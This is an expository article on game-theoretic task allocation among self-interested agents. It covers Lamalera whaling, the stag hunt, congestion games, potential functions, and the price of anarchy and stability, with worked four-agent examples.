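# How self-interested agents choose among several tasks, and when they coordinate

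## The problem and a small example

Task choice among several agents is a problem in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions in which each participant's outcome depends on what the others do. Each agent, which may be a person, a firm, a robot or a computer program, picks one of several tasks, and the reward depends on how many others pick the same task. Examples include scientists choosing research projects and robots choosing jobs. The central question is when agents who each make the best choice for themselves end up well divided among the tasks.

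The men of Lamalera, a whaling village on the Indonesian island of Lembata, can fish with nets or join the crew of a *téna*, a traditional boat that carries 8 to 14 men to hunt sperm whales and rays. The anthropologist Michael Alvard (2003), in *Kinship, Lineage, and an Evolutionary Perspective on Cooperative Hunting Groups in Indonesia*, recorded the crews on 853 hunts between May and August 1999. The 290 men who took part, about eleven to a boat, brought home 131 large animals and about 40 tonnes of meat. Killing prey from a téna is "impossible to accomplish alone", but men who hunt this way earn more per head than men who fish by themselves.

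That advantage is a long-run average, and single years can be quite different. Alvard reports in *The Adaptive Nature of Culture* that 1999 was a very poor year for whales. Returns per man were no better than those from fishing, and many hunters soon switched to other work. So the men do respond to the returns from each job. But each man could have chosen sensibly without the village as a whole having the right number of men in the boats.

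### Agents, payoffs and assignments

A *payoff* is what an agent gets out of the result, measured in whatever matters to that agent, such as meat, money or credit for a discovery. It differs from the value of the task. A whale holds the same amount of meat however the villagers divide it, but a crewman's payoff depends on the division. By custom, the villagers of Lamalera divide a sperm whale into 14 major shares, which go to the crew, to the craftsmen who build and equip the boat, to certain members of the lineage that owns it, and to two clans with a historical claim to the village site. A much simpler rule is *equal sharing*, under which the agents who worked on a task divide its value equally.

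An *assignment* specifies which agent works on which task. Its *total value* is the sum of the values of the tasks the agents complete under it, regardless of how that value is divided among them. Someone responsible for the team would normally want the assignment with the highest total value, but the agents may choose a different one because each considers only its own payoff.

A *stable assignment* is one in which no agent would earn more by switching tasks while everyone else's choice stays fixed. Game theorists call this a pure Nash equilibrium, where "pure" means that each agent settles on one task instead of choosing at random. A stable assignment is expected to last, but it can still waste most of what the team could have produced.

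In a *self-interested team*, agents work on shared tasks but each maximises its own payoff. In a *common-interest team*, all agents receive the same payoff, so their interests don't conflict, but they can still fail to coordinate. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road both want to avoid a collision, but they will crash if one keeps to the left and the other to the right.

An agent can be self-interested in this sense without being greedy, or even a person. Wei and Vasconcelos (2022), in *Strategic multi-task coordination over regular networks of robots*, study robots that each choose between two tasks. Working out the best allocation centrally can take a great deal of computation, and having the robots work it out among themselves takes radio traffic, which causes interference and drains batteries. To avoid both, Wei and Vasconcelos design each robot to sense the tasks and choose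 for itself, maximising its own expected payoff. That payoff is the fraction of its neighbours in the network that pick the same task, minus an amount proportional to the task's difficulty. When the tasks are similarly difficult, two neighbouring robots have two stable outcomes, since both can pick the first task or both can pick the second. There is a single stable outcome only when one task is much harder than the other.

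### Crowding and complementarity

The number of people who choose a task can raise or lower its value to each of them. *Group Activity Selection Problem* (Darmann, Elkind and colleagues, 2014) describes a workshop whose organisers offer a hike, a bus trip and a table tennis competition at the same time on a free afternoon. The bus has a fixed cost, so each extra passenger makes the trip cheaper for the others. This is an example of *complementarity*, where each extra worker (here, each extra participant) raises what joining the task is worth to the others. There is only one tennis table, so each extra player leaves less playing time for the others. This is an example of *crowding*, where each extra worker lowers what the others on the task receive. Organisers who ignore how many people join each activity risk having two bus passengers who each pay a high fare and 48 tennis players who share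 one table.

Many activities are complementary up to a certain group size and crowded beyond it. A hiker may want at least three companions but not a group so large that it slows down. People also differ in the group sizes they prefer, and this can rule out any stable assignment. Darmann and colleagues prove that for any number of agents from two up, some cases have no stable assignment, even with only one activity. Suppose, for example, that Ann will use the tennis table only if she has it to herself, and Bob will come only if he has company. If nobody is playing, Ann starts. Bob then joins her, so Ann leaves. Bob then leaves too, and the cycle repeats.

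Crowding arises naturally in scientific research. Kleinberg and Oren's *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit* models researchers who each pick a project and compete for credit with everyone else who picked it. When those who succeed at a project split the credit equally, each gets less credit if the project is popular.

As a project gets crowded, each person's share falls, which pushes people towards neglected projects but corrects the crowding only in part. Take two researchers and two projects, one worth 10 and the other worth 4, where either researcher could finish either project alone. If both work on the larger project, each gets 5. Moving to the smaller one would give 4, so both stay, and the team produces 10 when it could have produced 14. The second researcher adds nothing to the larger project, and their 5 comes entirely out of what the first would have received. *Incentives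 and Efficiency in Uncertain Collaborative Environments* (Bachrach, Syrgkanis and Vojnović, 2013) gives a larger example, with as many projects as players and with rewards in proportion to the quality of each player's work. In the only equilibrium, all the players put their whole effort into one project, although the best outcome would have them spread out over all the projects.

While crowding tends to put too many agents on a task, complementarity tends to put too few. A passenger who joins the bus lowers the fare for everyone already on it, but has no reason to count that saving when deciding whether to come.

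Complementarity is strongest in a *threshold task*, which yields nothing until a minimum number of agents join. Whaling from a téna comes close to this, because the boat is built for a crew of eight or more and three men in it would be unlikely to catch a whale.

### The stag hunt

The classic example of complementarity comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *A Discourse on Inequality* (1755), which describes early humans hunting a deer together. Each hunter knows that the hunt will succeed only if everyone stays at his post, but if a hare passes within reach of one of them, he will chase it "without scruple", caring little that his companions lose their deer. Rousseau used the example to show that people in this condition lacked foresight and could cooperate only as far as their present and obvious interest required.

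Turning the story into a game takes some filling in, as the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, points out. Rousseau does not specify what a hare is worth compared with a share of the deer, or how likely the hunt is to succeed if everyone stays. Skyrms makes the simplest assumptions: a hunter's chance of catching a hare does not depend on the others, nobody can catch a deer alone, and the chance of a successful deer hunt goes up sharply with the number of hunters. With two hunters, the payoffs might look like this:

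| | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **You hunt stag** | 4 | 0 |
| **You hunt hare** | 3 | 3 |

The assignment where both hunt stag is stable, because a hunter who switched to hare would lower their payoff from 4 to 3. The assignment where both hunt hare is also stable, because a hunter who went after the stag alone would get nothing. If both settle on hare, the result is a *coordination failure*, a stable assignment reached when another stable one would be better for both hunters.

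This can happen even when both hunters are rational. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either animal expects 2 from the stag (half of 4) and is sure of 3 from the hare. With these payoffs, the stag is the better choice only for a hunter who is more than 75% confident that the other will also choose it. The rational choice depends on each hunter's beliefs about the other, which the payoffs alone do not determine.

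A player who firmly believes the other will cooperate has reason enough to cooperate in a stag hunt, but not in the more famous prisoner's dilemma. In Skyrms's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 3 each and two who defect get 2 each, while a lone defector gets 4 and leaves the other player with 1. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Assuring team members about what the others will do can therefore fix a stag hunt, but it doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma that they face only once.

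Alvard argues that Lamalera's whaling belongs with the stag hunt, since men are better off cooperating than defecting. The argument depends on the village's rules for dividing meat. The main shares go only to the crews, craftsmen and lineage members of the boats that took part. Alvard suspects that without such shared rules, disputes over meat would be so damaging that the cooperation would collapse. If anyone could take meat from a whale brought ashore, men would have more reason to stay at home, and the game would be much closer to a prisoner's dilemma.

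Larger groups make the problem harder. David Hume observed that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand people could hardly do so. Skyrms reads this as a stag hunt with many players. If the work fails unless everyone takes part, each person has to trust all the others to turn up. If ten neighbours are each 90% likely to turn up, independently of one another, all ten will turn up only about 35% of the time.

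Skyrms also allows for a variant in which hare hunters get in each other's way, so each does slightly better if the others hunt stag. Many real teams face this mixture of a safe task that gets crowded and an ambitious one that needs a group.

### Four agents and two tasks

Four agents and two tasks are enough to produce that mixture. Task A is worth 2 if at least one agent does it, and extra agents add nothing. Task B is a threshold task, worth 12 if at least three agents do it and 0 otherwise. Each agent picks exactly one task, and the agents on a task share its value equally.

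Each of the four agents has two options, so there are 16 possible assignments. Because the agents are identical, the payoffs depend only on how many choose B, which leaves five cases.

| Agents on B | Agents on A | Payoff to each agent on B | Payoff to each agent on A | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | – | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 14 |
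| 4 | 0 | 3 | – | 12 |

Task A shows pure crowding. An agent working on it alone earns 2, and each agent's payoff falls to 1, 0.67 and 0.5 as a second, third and fourth agent join. On task B, one or two agents earn nothing. A third brings the group up to the threshold, and each of the three earns 4. If the fourth agent joins too, the value of B stays the same, each agent's share falls to 3, and nobody is left to do task A, so the total payoff drops from 14 to 12.

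Anyone running this team would want three agents on B and one on A. If the four agents had a common interest, for example because each received a quarter of the total value, they would want this too and would only have to decide who takes A. But when the agents on each task split its value equally, the agent on A earns 2 while each of the others earns 4, so each agent would rather someone else took A.

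Now suppose the four are self-interested, each knows the whole table, and nobody tells them what to do. Which row would they reach? Would the answer change if all four started on task A?

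## Describing the payoffs and finding the stable assignments

The four agents will stay in the assignment listed in a row of the table only if none of them would gain by switching tasks alone. To check this, we write each task's value as a function of the agents who join it, then write the rule that turns this value into a payoff for each agent. For each assignment, we then compare every agent's current payoff with what it would get by switching alone.

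In general, a task's value depends on which agents join, since the task may need a particular skill. Here the four agents are identical, so only the number on each task matters. If the agents on a task share its value equally, each of k agents on A earns 2/k, and each of k agents on B earns 12/k if k is at least three and nothing otherwise.

The agent must count itself among the workers on the new task. If three agents on B are earning 4 each, the agent on A would not earn 4 by joining them. It would be the fourth, and everyone on B would then earn 3. Write p(t, k) for the payoff to each agent on task t when k agents work on it. If task t has k agents and task u has j, an agent on t has no reason to move to u as long as

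p(t, k) ≥ p(u, j + 1).

Identical agents on the same task face the same comparison, so each row of the example needs at most two.

| Agents on B | Payoff before and after moving from A to B | Payoff before and after moving from B to A | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 → 0 | – | Yes |
| 1 | 0.67 → 0 | 0 → 0.5 | No |
| 2 | 1 → 4 | 0 → 0.67 | No |
| 3 | 2 → 3 | 4 → 1 | No |
| 4 | – | 3 → 2 | Yes |

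The only stable assignments are all four agents on A and all four on B. The assignment with the highest total value, three on B and one on A, is not stable because the agent on A can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by moving to B. That move lowers the total value from 14 to 12, but the agent that moves bears none of the loss.

If all four agents start on A, they stay there. The first agent to move to B would give up 0.5 and earn nothing, and the second would give up 0.67 and earn nothing. Only the third would gain by moving, so no agent has a reason to go first.

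Checking every assignment is quick for four agents, but 20 agents with five tasks have about 95 trillion assignments. When the agents are identical, only the number on each task matters, which leaves 10,626 cases to check. This shortcut does not work when agents differ. It therefore helps to know in advance whether a stable assignment exists and whether there is a faster way to find one.

### Rosenthal's proof

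The economist Robert Rosenthal proved in 1973 that a stable assignment always exists in *congestion games*, where payoffs depend only on how many agents choose each task. *Resource Sharing Games with Player-Specific Values* (Hut, 2025) describes how Rosenthal wrote the game as an optimisation problem and showed that every solution to it is a stable assignment. The quantity to optimise is a *potential function*, which gives each assignment a number that rises whenever a single agent increases its own payoff by switching tasks.

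To calculate it, imagine that the agents arrive at their tasks one at a time. Each agent adds to the potential the payoff it would get on arrival, when it shares the task with those already there but not with those who come later. If k agents end up on task t, they add

p(t, 1) + p(t, 2) + … + p(t, k),

and the potential is the total of these sums over all the tasks. The order of arrival makes no difference, because the first agent to reach a task always adds p(t, 1), whoever it is.

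Suppose one agent moves from task t, which has k agents, to task u, which has j. The sum for t loses its last term, p(t, k), which was the agent's old payoff. The sum for u gains the term p(u, j + 1), which is the agent's new payoff. So the potential changes by the same amount as the agent's payoff, and every profitable switch raises the potential. There are finitely many assignments, so at least one has the highest potential. No agent in that assignment can gain by switching, so it is stable.

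The proof also shows that agents who keep making profitable switches, one at a time, never return to an earlier assignment. Each switch raises the potential, so they must eventually stop, and they can stop only at a stable assignment. The proof holds whether payoffs rise or fall as more agents join a task, so it covers threshold tasks as well as crowded ones. It also holds when some tasks are open only to some agents, because the switches that remain possible change the potential in the same way.

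In the four-agent example, the successive terms are 2, 1, 0.67 and 0.5 for task A, and 0, 0, 4 and 3 for task B. With three agents on B and one on A, the potential is 2 + (0 + 0 + 4) = 6.

| Agents on B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential | 4.17 | 3.67 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Total value | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 12 |

When one agent switches tasks, the team moves one column left or right in the table. The potential has a local peak at each end of the table, and these peaks are the two stable assignments. It is lowest with two agents on B, where switching in either direction raises an agent's payoff, from 1 to 4 for an agent who moves to B and from 0 to 0.67 for one who moves to A. From there, the outcome depends on who moves first. The potential is highest with all four agents on B, but total value is highest with three.

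The potential guarantees that switching eventually ends, but this can take a long time. In the general congestion game, an agent chooses a combination of resources, such as all the roads on a route. *Congestion Games with Complementarities* (2017) reports that sequences of profitable switches in such games can be exponentially long. Finding a stable assignment by any method is "PLS-complete", which *Approximate Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games* (2011) informally describes as being as hard as it could be for a problem that has a potential function.

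When each agent picks only one task, switching ends quickly. Whether a switch is profitable depends only on which of two payoffs is larger, so replacing every payoff with its rank among all possible payoffs doesn't change any decision. With n agents and m tasks, there are at most n × m different payoffs, so the highest rank is at most n × m. A potential built from ranks is a sum of n ranks, so it can't exceed n² × m, and each profitable switch raises it by at least 1. With four agents and two tasks, there are therefore fewer than 32 switches. In the example, no run of profitable switches is longer than two.

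*Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria* (2014) shows that if a rule for dividing a task's value leaves at least one stable assignment in every game, whatever choices the agents have, it must be a weighted version of the Shapley value. The Shapley value pays each agent the average of what it would add to the group over every possible order of arrival. Weighted Shapley rules always produce a game with a potential, so any rule that guarantees a stable assignment also guarantees a potential, though the potential is sometimes a list of numbers instead of a single number. When the agents are identical, the Shapley value is the same as equal sharing.

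### Agents with different skills

Rosenthal's proof no longer applies when agents differ in skill, because an agent's payoff then depends on which agents share its task, not only on how many. *Project Games* (Bilò, 2023) models this situation. Each agent chooses one project from its own list and has a positive weight for each project, which represents how much the agent can contribute to it. The agents on a project share its reward in proportion to their weights, so an agent of weight 2 who works with an agent of weight 1 gets two-thirds of the reward.

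A stable assignment can exist even when agents have different weights. Suppose each agent's weight is the same on every project and all agents agree on what each project is worth. An agent then earns its weight times the project's rate, which is the reward divided by the total weight of the agents on the project.

When an agent makes a profitable switch, the rate of the project it leaves goes up, because less weight now shares the reward. The rate of the project it joins goes down but stays above the old rate of the project it left, since otherwise the switch would not have been profitable. Both rates are now higher than the lower of the two old ones. If you list the rates of all the projects from lowest to highest, each profitable switch therefore moves the list up in dictionary order. The same list can never come back, so switching must stop at a stable assignment.

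Agents may also disagree about what the tasks are worth. The game theorist Igal Milchtaich proved that a stable assignment still exists if each agent picks one task and has its own payoff function, provided that every payoff falls as the task gets more crowded. *Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games with Complementarities and Beyond* (2024) reports that one-task games also always have a stable assignment when agents have different weights but share a common cost function. A stable assignment is not guaranteed when agents differ in both ways. Milchtaich constructed a one-task game with no stable assignment, in which each of the three players has their own weight and cost functions.

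The guarantee can also fail when agents choose several things at once. In Hut's example, libraries draw books from a shared depot. Each library expects a different number of loans from each book, and libraries that choose the same book each hold it for an equal part of the year. Games like this may have no stable assignment.

When projects need a minimum amount of work, there may be no stable assignment even with only two agents. Soundy, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Game-theoretic Analysis of Effort Allocation of Contributors to Public Projects*, study contributors to projects, such as new software features, that are useless until complete. Suppose there are two projects, each worth 6 and each needing a combined skill of 2. One agent has skill 2 and the other has skill 1. If they work on the same project, the skilled agent gets 4 and the other gets 2. If they work on different projects,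 the skilled agent gets 6 and the other gets nothing, because it can't finish a project alone. The skilled agent gains by leaving a shared project, and the other gains by joining the skilled agent, so no assignment is stable.

John Nash proved that such a game still has an equilibrium if agents may choose at random. In this equilibrium, each agent picks either project with probability one half, and the first agent's expected payoff is 5 and the second's is 1. The person running the team can use this to predict average results, but it does not provide a lasting division of labour.

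Soundy and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a game has a stable assignment is *NP-complete*. No known algorithm solves NP-complete problems in time that grows only polynomially with their size. The result holds even when effort doesn't reduce an agent's payoff, each agent picks a single project and an agent's skill is the same on every project. The proof starts from a known hard problem, deciding whether a set of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. The numbers become the agents' skills, and two of the projects each need exactly half of the total skill. Soundy and colleagues set the remaining payoffs so that a stable assignment exists only if the numbers can be split this way.

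Finding a stable assignment is easy under narrower conditions. If even the least skilled agent can finish any project alone, and the agents agree on each project's value, they can choose in turn from the most to the least skilled. Each takes the best project given the choices already made, and Soundy and colleagues prove that nobody will later want to change. They also give an algorithm for a small, fixed number of projects. It checks the possible totals of skill on each project instead of every possible assignment, and it runs in manageable time unless the skill numbers are very large.

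Soundy and colleagues extend the method of choosing in turn to projects with higher thresholds, provided all the agents are equally skilled, as they are in the four-agent example. There, the first agent would get 2 on A and nothing on B, so it takes A. The second would get 1 on A and nothing on B, so it also takes A, as do the third and fourth. The method quickly finds a stable assignment, but that assignment is worth only 2, and another stable assignment is worth 12.

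### Agents who care about group size

Agents may have equal skills but prefer different team sizes. In the group activity selection problem of Darmann and colleagues, each agent ranks every combination of an activity and a number of participants, along with the option of doing nothing. One agent might rank a hike with four people first, then a bus trip with ten, then staying at home. In a stable assignment, nobody would rather drop out or join another activity.

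Ann, who will play table tennis only alone, and Bob, who will play only with company, have no stable assignment because they have opposite preferences about group size in the same activity. Milchtaich's theorem does not apply to them because it requires payoffs to fall as the group grows, and Bob's payoff rises. Suppose instead that each agent accepts or rejects each group size, and that anyone who accepts a certain size also accepts every larger one. The agents can then join one by one until nobody else wants to join. The resulting assignment is stable because a new arrival never makes anyone want to leave.

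Finding a stable assignment is NP-hard in general (at least as hard as any NP-complete problem), but real teams often have features that make it easier. For example, many agents may share the same preferences, so that a large group contains only a few types. *Group Activity Selection with Few Agent Types* (Ganian, Ordyniak and Rahul, 2018) studies this case. When agents only accept or reject each group size, the paper gives an algorithm whose running time may rise steeply with the number of types and activities but only polynomially with the number of agents. A workshop of 500 people with three sets of preferences and four activities is therefore much easier than one where all 500 differ. When agents rank the options in full, the paper gives strong evidence that no such algorithm exists. The problem can still be solved in polynomial time for any fixed number of types, but the exponent grows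 with that number.

Igarashi, Bredereck and colleagues (2017), in *Group Activity Selection on Social Networks*, add a network of which agents know each other. A group can take part in an activity only if links within the group connect all its members. This requirement can remove a stable assignment that would otherwise exist.

For example, suppose Ann will play table tennis either alone or in a threesome, Bob will play with one or more others, Carol will play only in a threesome, and Dan will not play at all. If anyone can team up with anyone, the assignment in which Ann, Bob and Carol play and Dan does not is stable. Now suppose Ann knows only Bob, Bob also knows Dan, and Dan also knows Carol. Carol can reach the others only through Dan, who refuses to play, so the threesome is impossible. Only Ann and Bob are left, and they return to their cycle of joining and leaving.

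A simple network makes many problems about forming groups easier to solve, but Igarashi and colleagues prove that this one stays NP-hard even if the network is a single line of agents or a star with one agent at the centre. On networks without loops, the problem becomes easier in two cases. If any number of groups can do the same activity at once, as with hikes, a polynomial-time algorithm either finds a stable assignment or shows that none exists. There may still be none, because Bob would follow Ann from table to table however many tables there were. If each activity can take only one group but there are few activities, the problem can be solved by an algorithm whose running time grows steeply only with the number of activities. Ganian and colleagues note that on networks with loops, the problem can be hard even with one activity.

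These hardness results describe how the difficulty of the worst cases grows with team size, so they don't matter for a small team. A manager with six agents and three tasks can quickly check all 729 assignments. But the lack of a stable assignment is a problem for a team of any size.

### Agents who divide their effort

Polevoy, Trajanovski and de Weerdt (2023), in *When Effort May Fail*, analyse games in which each agent divides a budget of effort among several projects, and a project's value is proportional to the total effort it receives. Agents share a project's value equally if they each contribute at least a certain fraction of what its largest contributor does. This minimum applies to each contributor, whereas the minimum in a threshold task applies to the project as a whole.

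The main example has two scientists, a junior with 5 hours to spend and a senior with 20, and two papers. The first paper earns 4 points of recognition per hour of work and the second earns 2. To count as an author, a scientist must do at least 20% as much work as the other one. Suppose the junior scientist spends 4 hours on the first paper and 1 on the second, while the senior spends 10 on each. The first paper earns 56 points, or 28 each. The second earns 22, all of which go to the senior scientist, because 1 hour is less than 20% of 10. The junior scientist would gain 2 points by moving that hour to the first paper, so this division is unstable. If both spend all their hours on the first paper, they get 50 points each and neither can gain by moving hours.

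The minimum strongly affects stability. When the minimum is zero, everyone gets an equal share of each project, including those who did no work on it. All the agents then receive the same payoff, making them a common-interest team. Polevoy and colleagues show that the stable divisions are exactly those in which everyone works only on the most valuable projects, which is also the best outcome for the team.

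At the other extreme, only the largest contributor gets credit. With the same two papers, the assignment is stable if the senior scientist puts 20 hours into the first and the junior scientist puts 5 hours into the second. The senior scientist could take over the second paper with slightly more than 5 hours, but would gain about 20 there and lose just as much on the first.

If the first paper earned 3 per hour instead of 4, the senior scientist would give up only about 15 by taking over the second paper, and no division of hours would be stable. Whenever the junior scientist works on the second paper, the senior wants to outdo that work by as small a margin as possible, and any margin could be smaller. If the senior stays away from the second paper, the junior works on it and gets the credit. Polevoy and colleagues give the general conditions for a stable division in which everyone gets some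 credit. In this case, those conditions require the better paper to earn at least twice as much per hour as the other.

Stability returns if payoffs change smoothly with effort. In the game studied by Sonin, Gaitsgori and Malinovsky (2026), in *The Game of Marginal Utilities*, investors with fixed resources spread them over several projects. An investor who puts x into a project earns

a × x / (b + X),

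where X is the total that all the investors put in, a is the project's return and b is a stake that was already there. Each extra unit an investor adds to a project brings in less than the one before, and other investors' money dilutes its share. Sonin and colleagues prove that this game always has exactly one Nash equilibrium. At that equilibrium, the last unit an investor puts in earns the same on every project that the investor uses, and would earn no more on any other.

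In equilibrium, if the projects are ranked by a/b, each investor invests in every project from the top of the list down to some cut-off, and richer investors go at least as far down as poorer ones. In one example with five projects and investors who have 15, 14, 3 and 1 units, the two richest invest in all five projects, the third in the top four and the poorest in the top three.

Investors who take turns responding to each other may never reach the equilibrium, because the game generally has no potential function to rule out cycles. Sonin and colleagues give an example with two projects and two investors, one with 70 units and the other with 1. When the small investor is in the second project, the large one does best with 42.4 units in the first. The small investor then moves to the first project, and the large one raises its investment there to about 50.4. In response, the small investor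 returns to the second project, and the cycle repeats.

When the large investor adds money to a project it mostly holds, the extra units mainly dilute its own earlier ones. Where the small investor is also present, part of the dilution falls on that rival, so the large investor adds money there. The cycle disappears if both investors gradually move resources, at the same time, towards the projects with higher marginal returns. Sonin and colleagues prove that this leads to the equilibrium from any starting point if the steps are small enough.

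The equilibrium is simpler if the projects have no existing stakes, because every investor then splits its resources in proportion to the projects' returns. Suppose the agents in the four-agent example could divide their effort in this way. Each agent has one unit of effort, B needs three units in total, and any effort at all is enough for A. The agents share each task's value in proportion to the effort they put in. The proportional split puts 6/7 of each agent's effort into B and 1/7 into A. B receives about 3.43 units, above its threshold, so the team completes both tasks. Each agent earns 3.5, and the team reaches the best total value of 14.

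This relies on A needing so little effort. If A needed a full unit, the team could complete both tasks only by putting exactly three units into B and one into A. If each agent split its effort this way, any one of them could raise its payoff from 3.5 to about 3.69 by moving its quarter-unit from A to B, although A would fail. In both versions, it is still stable for all four agents to put all their effort into A, because none can reach B's threshold alone.

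## Measuring what is lost when agents choose for themselves

The best assignment in the four-agent example is worth 14, but the two stable assignments are worth 12 (all on B) and 2 (all on A). Game theorists summarise gaps like these with two ratios, each of which equals 1 when no value is lost. The *price of anarchy* is the best total value divided by that of the worst stable assignment, which here is 14/2 = 7. The *price of stability* is the best total value divided by that of the best stable assignment, which here is 14/12, or about 1.17.

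In *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics*, Bachrach, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2018) consider the worst stable assignment too pessimistic a prediction when agents can cooperate. The best one may be too optimistic, because finding and reaching it may take a lot of cooperation.

Together, the two ratios separate two kinds of loss. Moving from the best assignment (14) to the best stable one (12) lowers the team's total by 2. Crowding causes this loss, because the agent on A would rather join B. Moving from the better stable assignment (12) to the worse one (2) lowers the total by another 10. This loss is a coordination failure, since each agent earns 0.5 on A but would earn 3 if all of them moved to B. The price of anarchy is the product of the two losses written as ratios, 14/12 × 12/2 = 7.

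Some games have only one of these losses. When two researchers choose between projects worth 10 and 4, the only stable assignment has both on the larger project, so the price of anarchy and the price of stability are both 14/10 = 1.4, and all of the loss comes from crowding. In the stag hunt, the two stable outcomes have total values of 8 and 6, so the price of stability is 1, the price of anarchy is about 1.33, and all of the loss comes from coordination failure.

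The team's manager could end the coordination failure by credibly announcing that everyone is moving to B, as assurance does in a stag hunt, but no announcement would keep one agent on A.

### How large each loss can get

When tasks are like A, which one agent can complete and where extra agents add nothing, crowding can lose at most half the value of the best assignment. Take any stable assignment, and for each task in the best assignment that nobody is currently doing, pick an agent who would do it there. That agent could switch now and keep the task's whole value, so in a stable assignment it must already earn at least that much. The neglected tasks together are therefore worth no more than the agents' current payoffs, which add up to the current total value. The other tasks in the best assignment are already being done, so they are also worth no more than the current total. Together,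 the two groups are worth at most twice the value of the stable assignment.

A team can come close to this limit. Suppose ten agents choose among ten tasks, one worth 10 and the others worth 0.99 each. All ten work on the large task, since a tenth of it is worth 1, more than any other task, and they produce 10. If they spread out, one to a task, they would produce 18.91. Having all ten on the large task is the only stable assignment, so the price of anarchy and the price of stability are both 1.89.

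The same limit applies more widely when returns diminish, meaning that each extra worker adds less than the one before. *Efficiency and the Redistribution of Welfare* (Bachrach, Syrgkanis and Vojnović, Microsoft Research, 2012) shows that the price of anarchy is then at most 2 if every agent earns at least its marginal contribution, which is the total value with the agent minus the total value without it. Equal sharing meets this condition when the agents are identical, because under diminishing returns the average contribution is at least as large as the last one. The limit also covers agents who never settle on one task, as long as each does at least as well over time as it would have by sticking to any single choice. *Compensation Design* (2026) shows similarly that when agents have costs and are paid from a limited budget, every stable outcome reaches about half the best value, provided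 each agent's cost is a small part of the budget.

The worst cases tend to involve easy projects. *Incentives and Efficiency in Uncertain Collaborative Environments* explains that players would rather crowd onto an easy, low-value project than try alone at a hard one worth much more. Losses are smaller when value rises more steadily with effort. Bachrach, Syrgkanis and Vojnović find that the price of anarchy is at most about 1.25 when a project's value is proportional to total effort raised to a power between 0 and 1 and rewards are proportional to effort.

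Equal sharing does much worse when agents differ. In an example from the same report, ten agents can work on a shared project that produces 10 per unit of effort. One agent has a full unit of effort and the other nine have almost none. The able agent also has a private project that produces 2 per unit. It would receive only a tenth of the 10 it produces on the shared project, so it chooses the private one. The team gets about 2 instead of about 10, and this is the only stable outcome. In general, under equal sharing with diminishing returns, the ratio of the best total value to the worst stable one can be as large as the number of agents on the largest project. *Profit Sharing and Efficiency in Utility Games* compares equal sharing with two rules based on the value an agent adds by joining a team or removes by leaving it, and gives the exact worst-case ratio for each.

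With complementarity, there is no limit on how much value can be lost. When all four agents are on A, an agent that moves to B alone gets nothing, however much B is worth. Raising the value of B therefore raises the best total value, but the worst stable assignment still has a total value of 2.

| Value of B | Best total value | Best stable | Worst stable | Price of stability | Price of anarchy |
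|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 12 | 14 | 12 | 2 | 1.17 | 7 |
| 120 | 122 | 120 | 2 | 1.02 | 61 |
| 1,200 | 1,202 | 1,200 | 2 | 1.002 | 601 |

When B is worth 6, three agents on B and one on A is a stable assignment. Each agent earns 2. The agent on A would get only 1.5 by moving to B, and an agent on B would get only 1 by moving to A. Crowding loss appears only once B is worth more than 8, because the fourth agent then earns more from a quarter of B than from all of A. The price of stability is highest at that point, about 1.25, and falls towards 1 as B becomes more valuable and leaving A undone matters less. The price of anarchy grows without limit as B becomes more valuable.

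### When groups can move together

So far, an assignment has counted as stable if no agent gains by moving alone. But three agents on A could agree to move to B together, and each would then earn 4 instead of 0.5. In a *strong equilibrium*, a concept the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced in 1959, no group of agents can all gain by moving together.

The team is in a strong equilibrium when all four agents are on B, but not when all four are on A. If one agent moved from B to A, it would get 2, and if two moved together, they would get 1 each, less than the 3 they earn now. The agents would not agree to move to the best assignment either, because whoever took A would drop from 3 to 2. The *strong price of anarchy*, which divides the best total value by that of the worst strong equilibrium, is therefore 14/12. Letting agents move in groups removes the coordination failure but not the crowding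 loss.

The difference can be very large when agents share costs. Suppose two buses run the same route, one costing 100 and the other 1, and the passengers on each split its cost equally. If 100 passengers all take the expensive bus, each pays 1. Anyone who moved to the cheap bus alone would still pay 1, so nobody has a reason to do so, and the group pays 100 times what it needs to. But any two passengers could move together and pay 0.50 each. Bachrach and colleagues report that in such games with n players, the worst stable outcome can cost n times as much as the best one, while the worst strong equilibrium costs at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n times as much, or about 5.2 times for 100 players.

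When each agent picks one task and payoffs fall as a task gets busier, every stable assignment is already a strong equilibrium, so letting agents move as a group does not help. For example, the two researchers on the project worth 10 would not agree to split up, because the one who took the smaller project would drop from 5 to 4.

In their 2018 paper, Bachrach and colleagues prove that every strong equilibrium is worth at least half the best assignment if each agent earns at least its marginal contribution and no agent lowers the total value by taking part. Unlike the earlier result, this one doesn't need diminishing returns. The proof imagines a series of proposals:

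1. Start from a strong equilibrium and propose that everyone switch to the best assignment. At least one agent would not gain, since otherwise they would all have moved already.
2. Let that agent stay where it is, and make the same proposal to the rest. Again, at least one would not gain. Continue until every agent has refused.
3. Each agent that refuses already earns at least what the switch would have paid it, which is at least what it would have added to the team. So each refusal lowers the total value by no more than the refusing agent's current payoff.
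4. Together, the refusals take the team from the best assignment back to the current one. The gap between the two is therefore no larger than the sum of the current payoffs, which is the current total value.

If each agent receives only a fraction 1/k of its marginal contribution, the factor rises from 2 to k + 1. Equal sharing among at most k agents always gives each agent at least that fraction. For the four-agent example, the limit is therefore 5, far above the actual figure of 1.17.

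The dependence on group size is unavoidable in general. Bachrach, Syrgkanis and Vojnović prove that if a rule divides each project's value based only on that project, its strong price of anarchy can be as high as k, the largest number of participants in any project. Suppose four agents can do a project worth 4 that fails unless all of them take part. However they divide the 4, at least one agent gets 1 or less. If that agent also has a private project worth 1.01, it will leave, the shared project will fail, and the team will produce 1.01 instead of 4.

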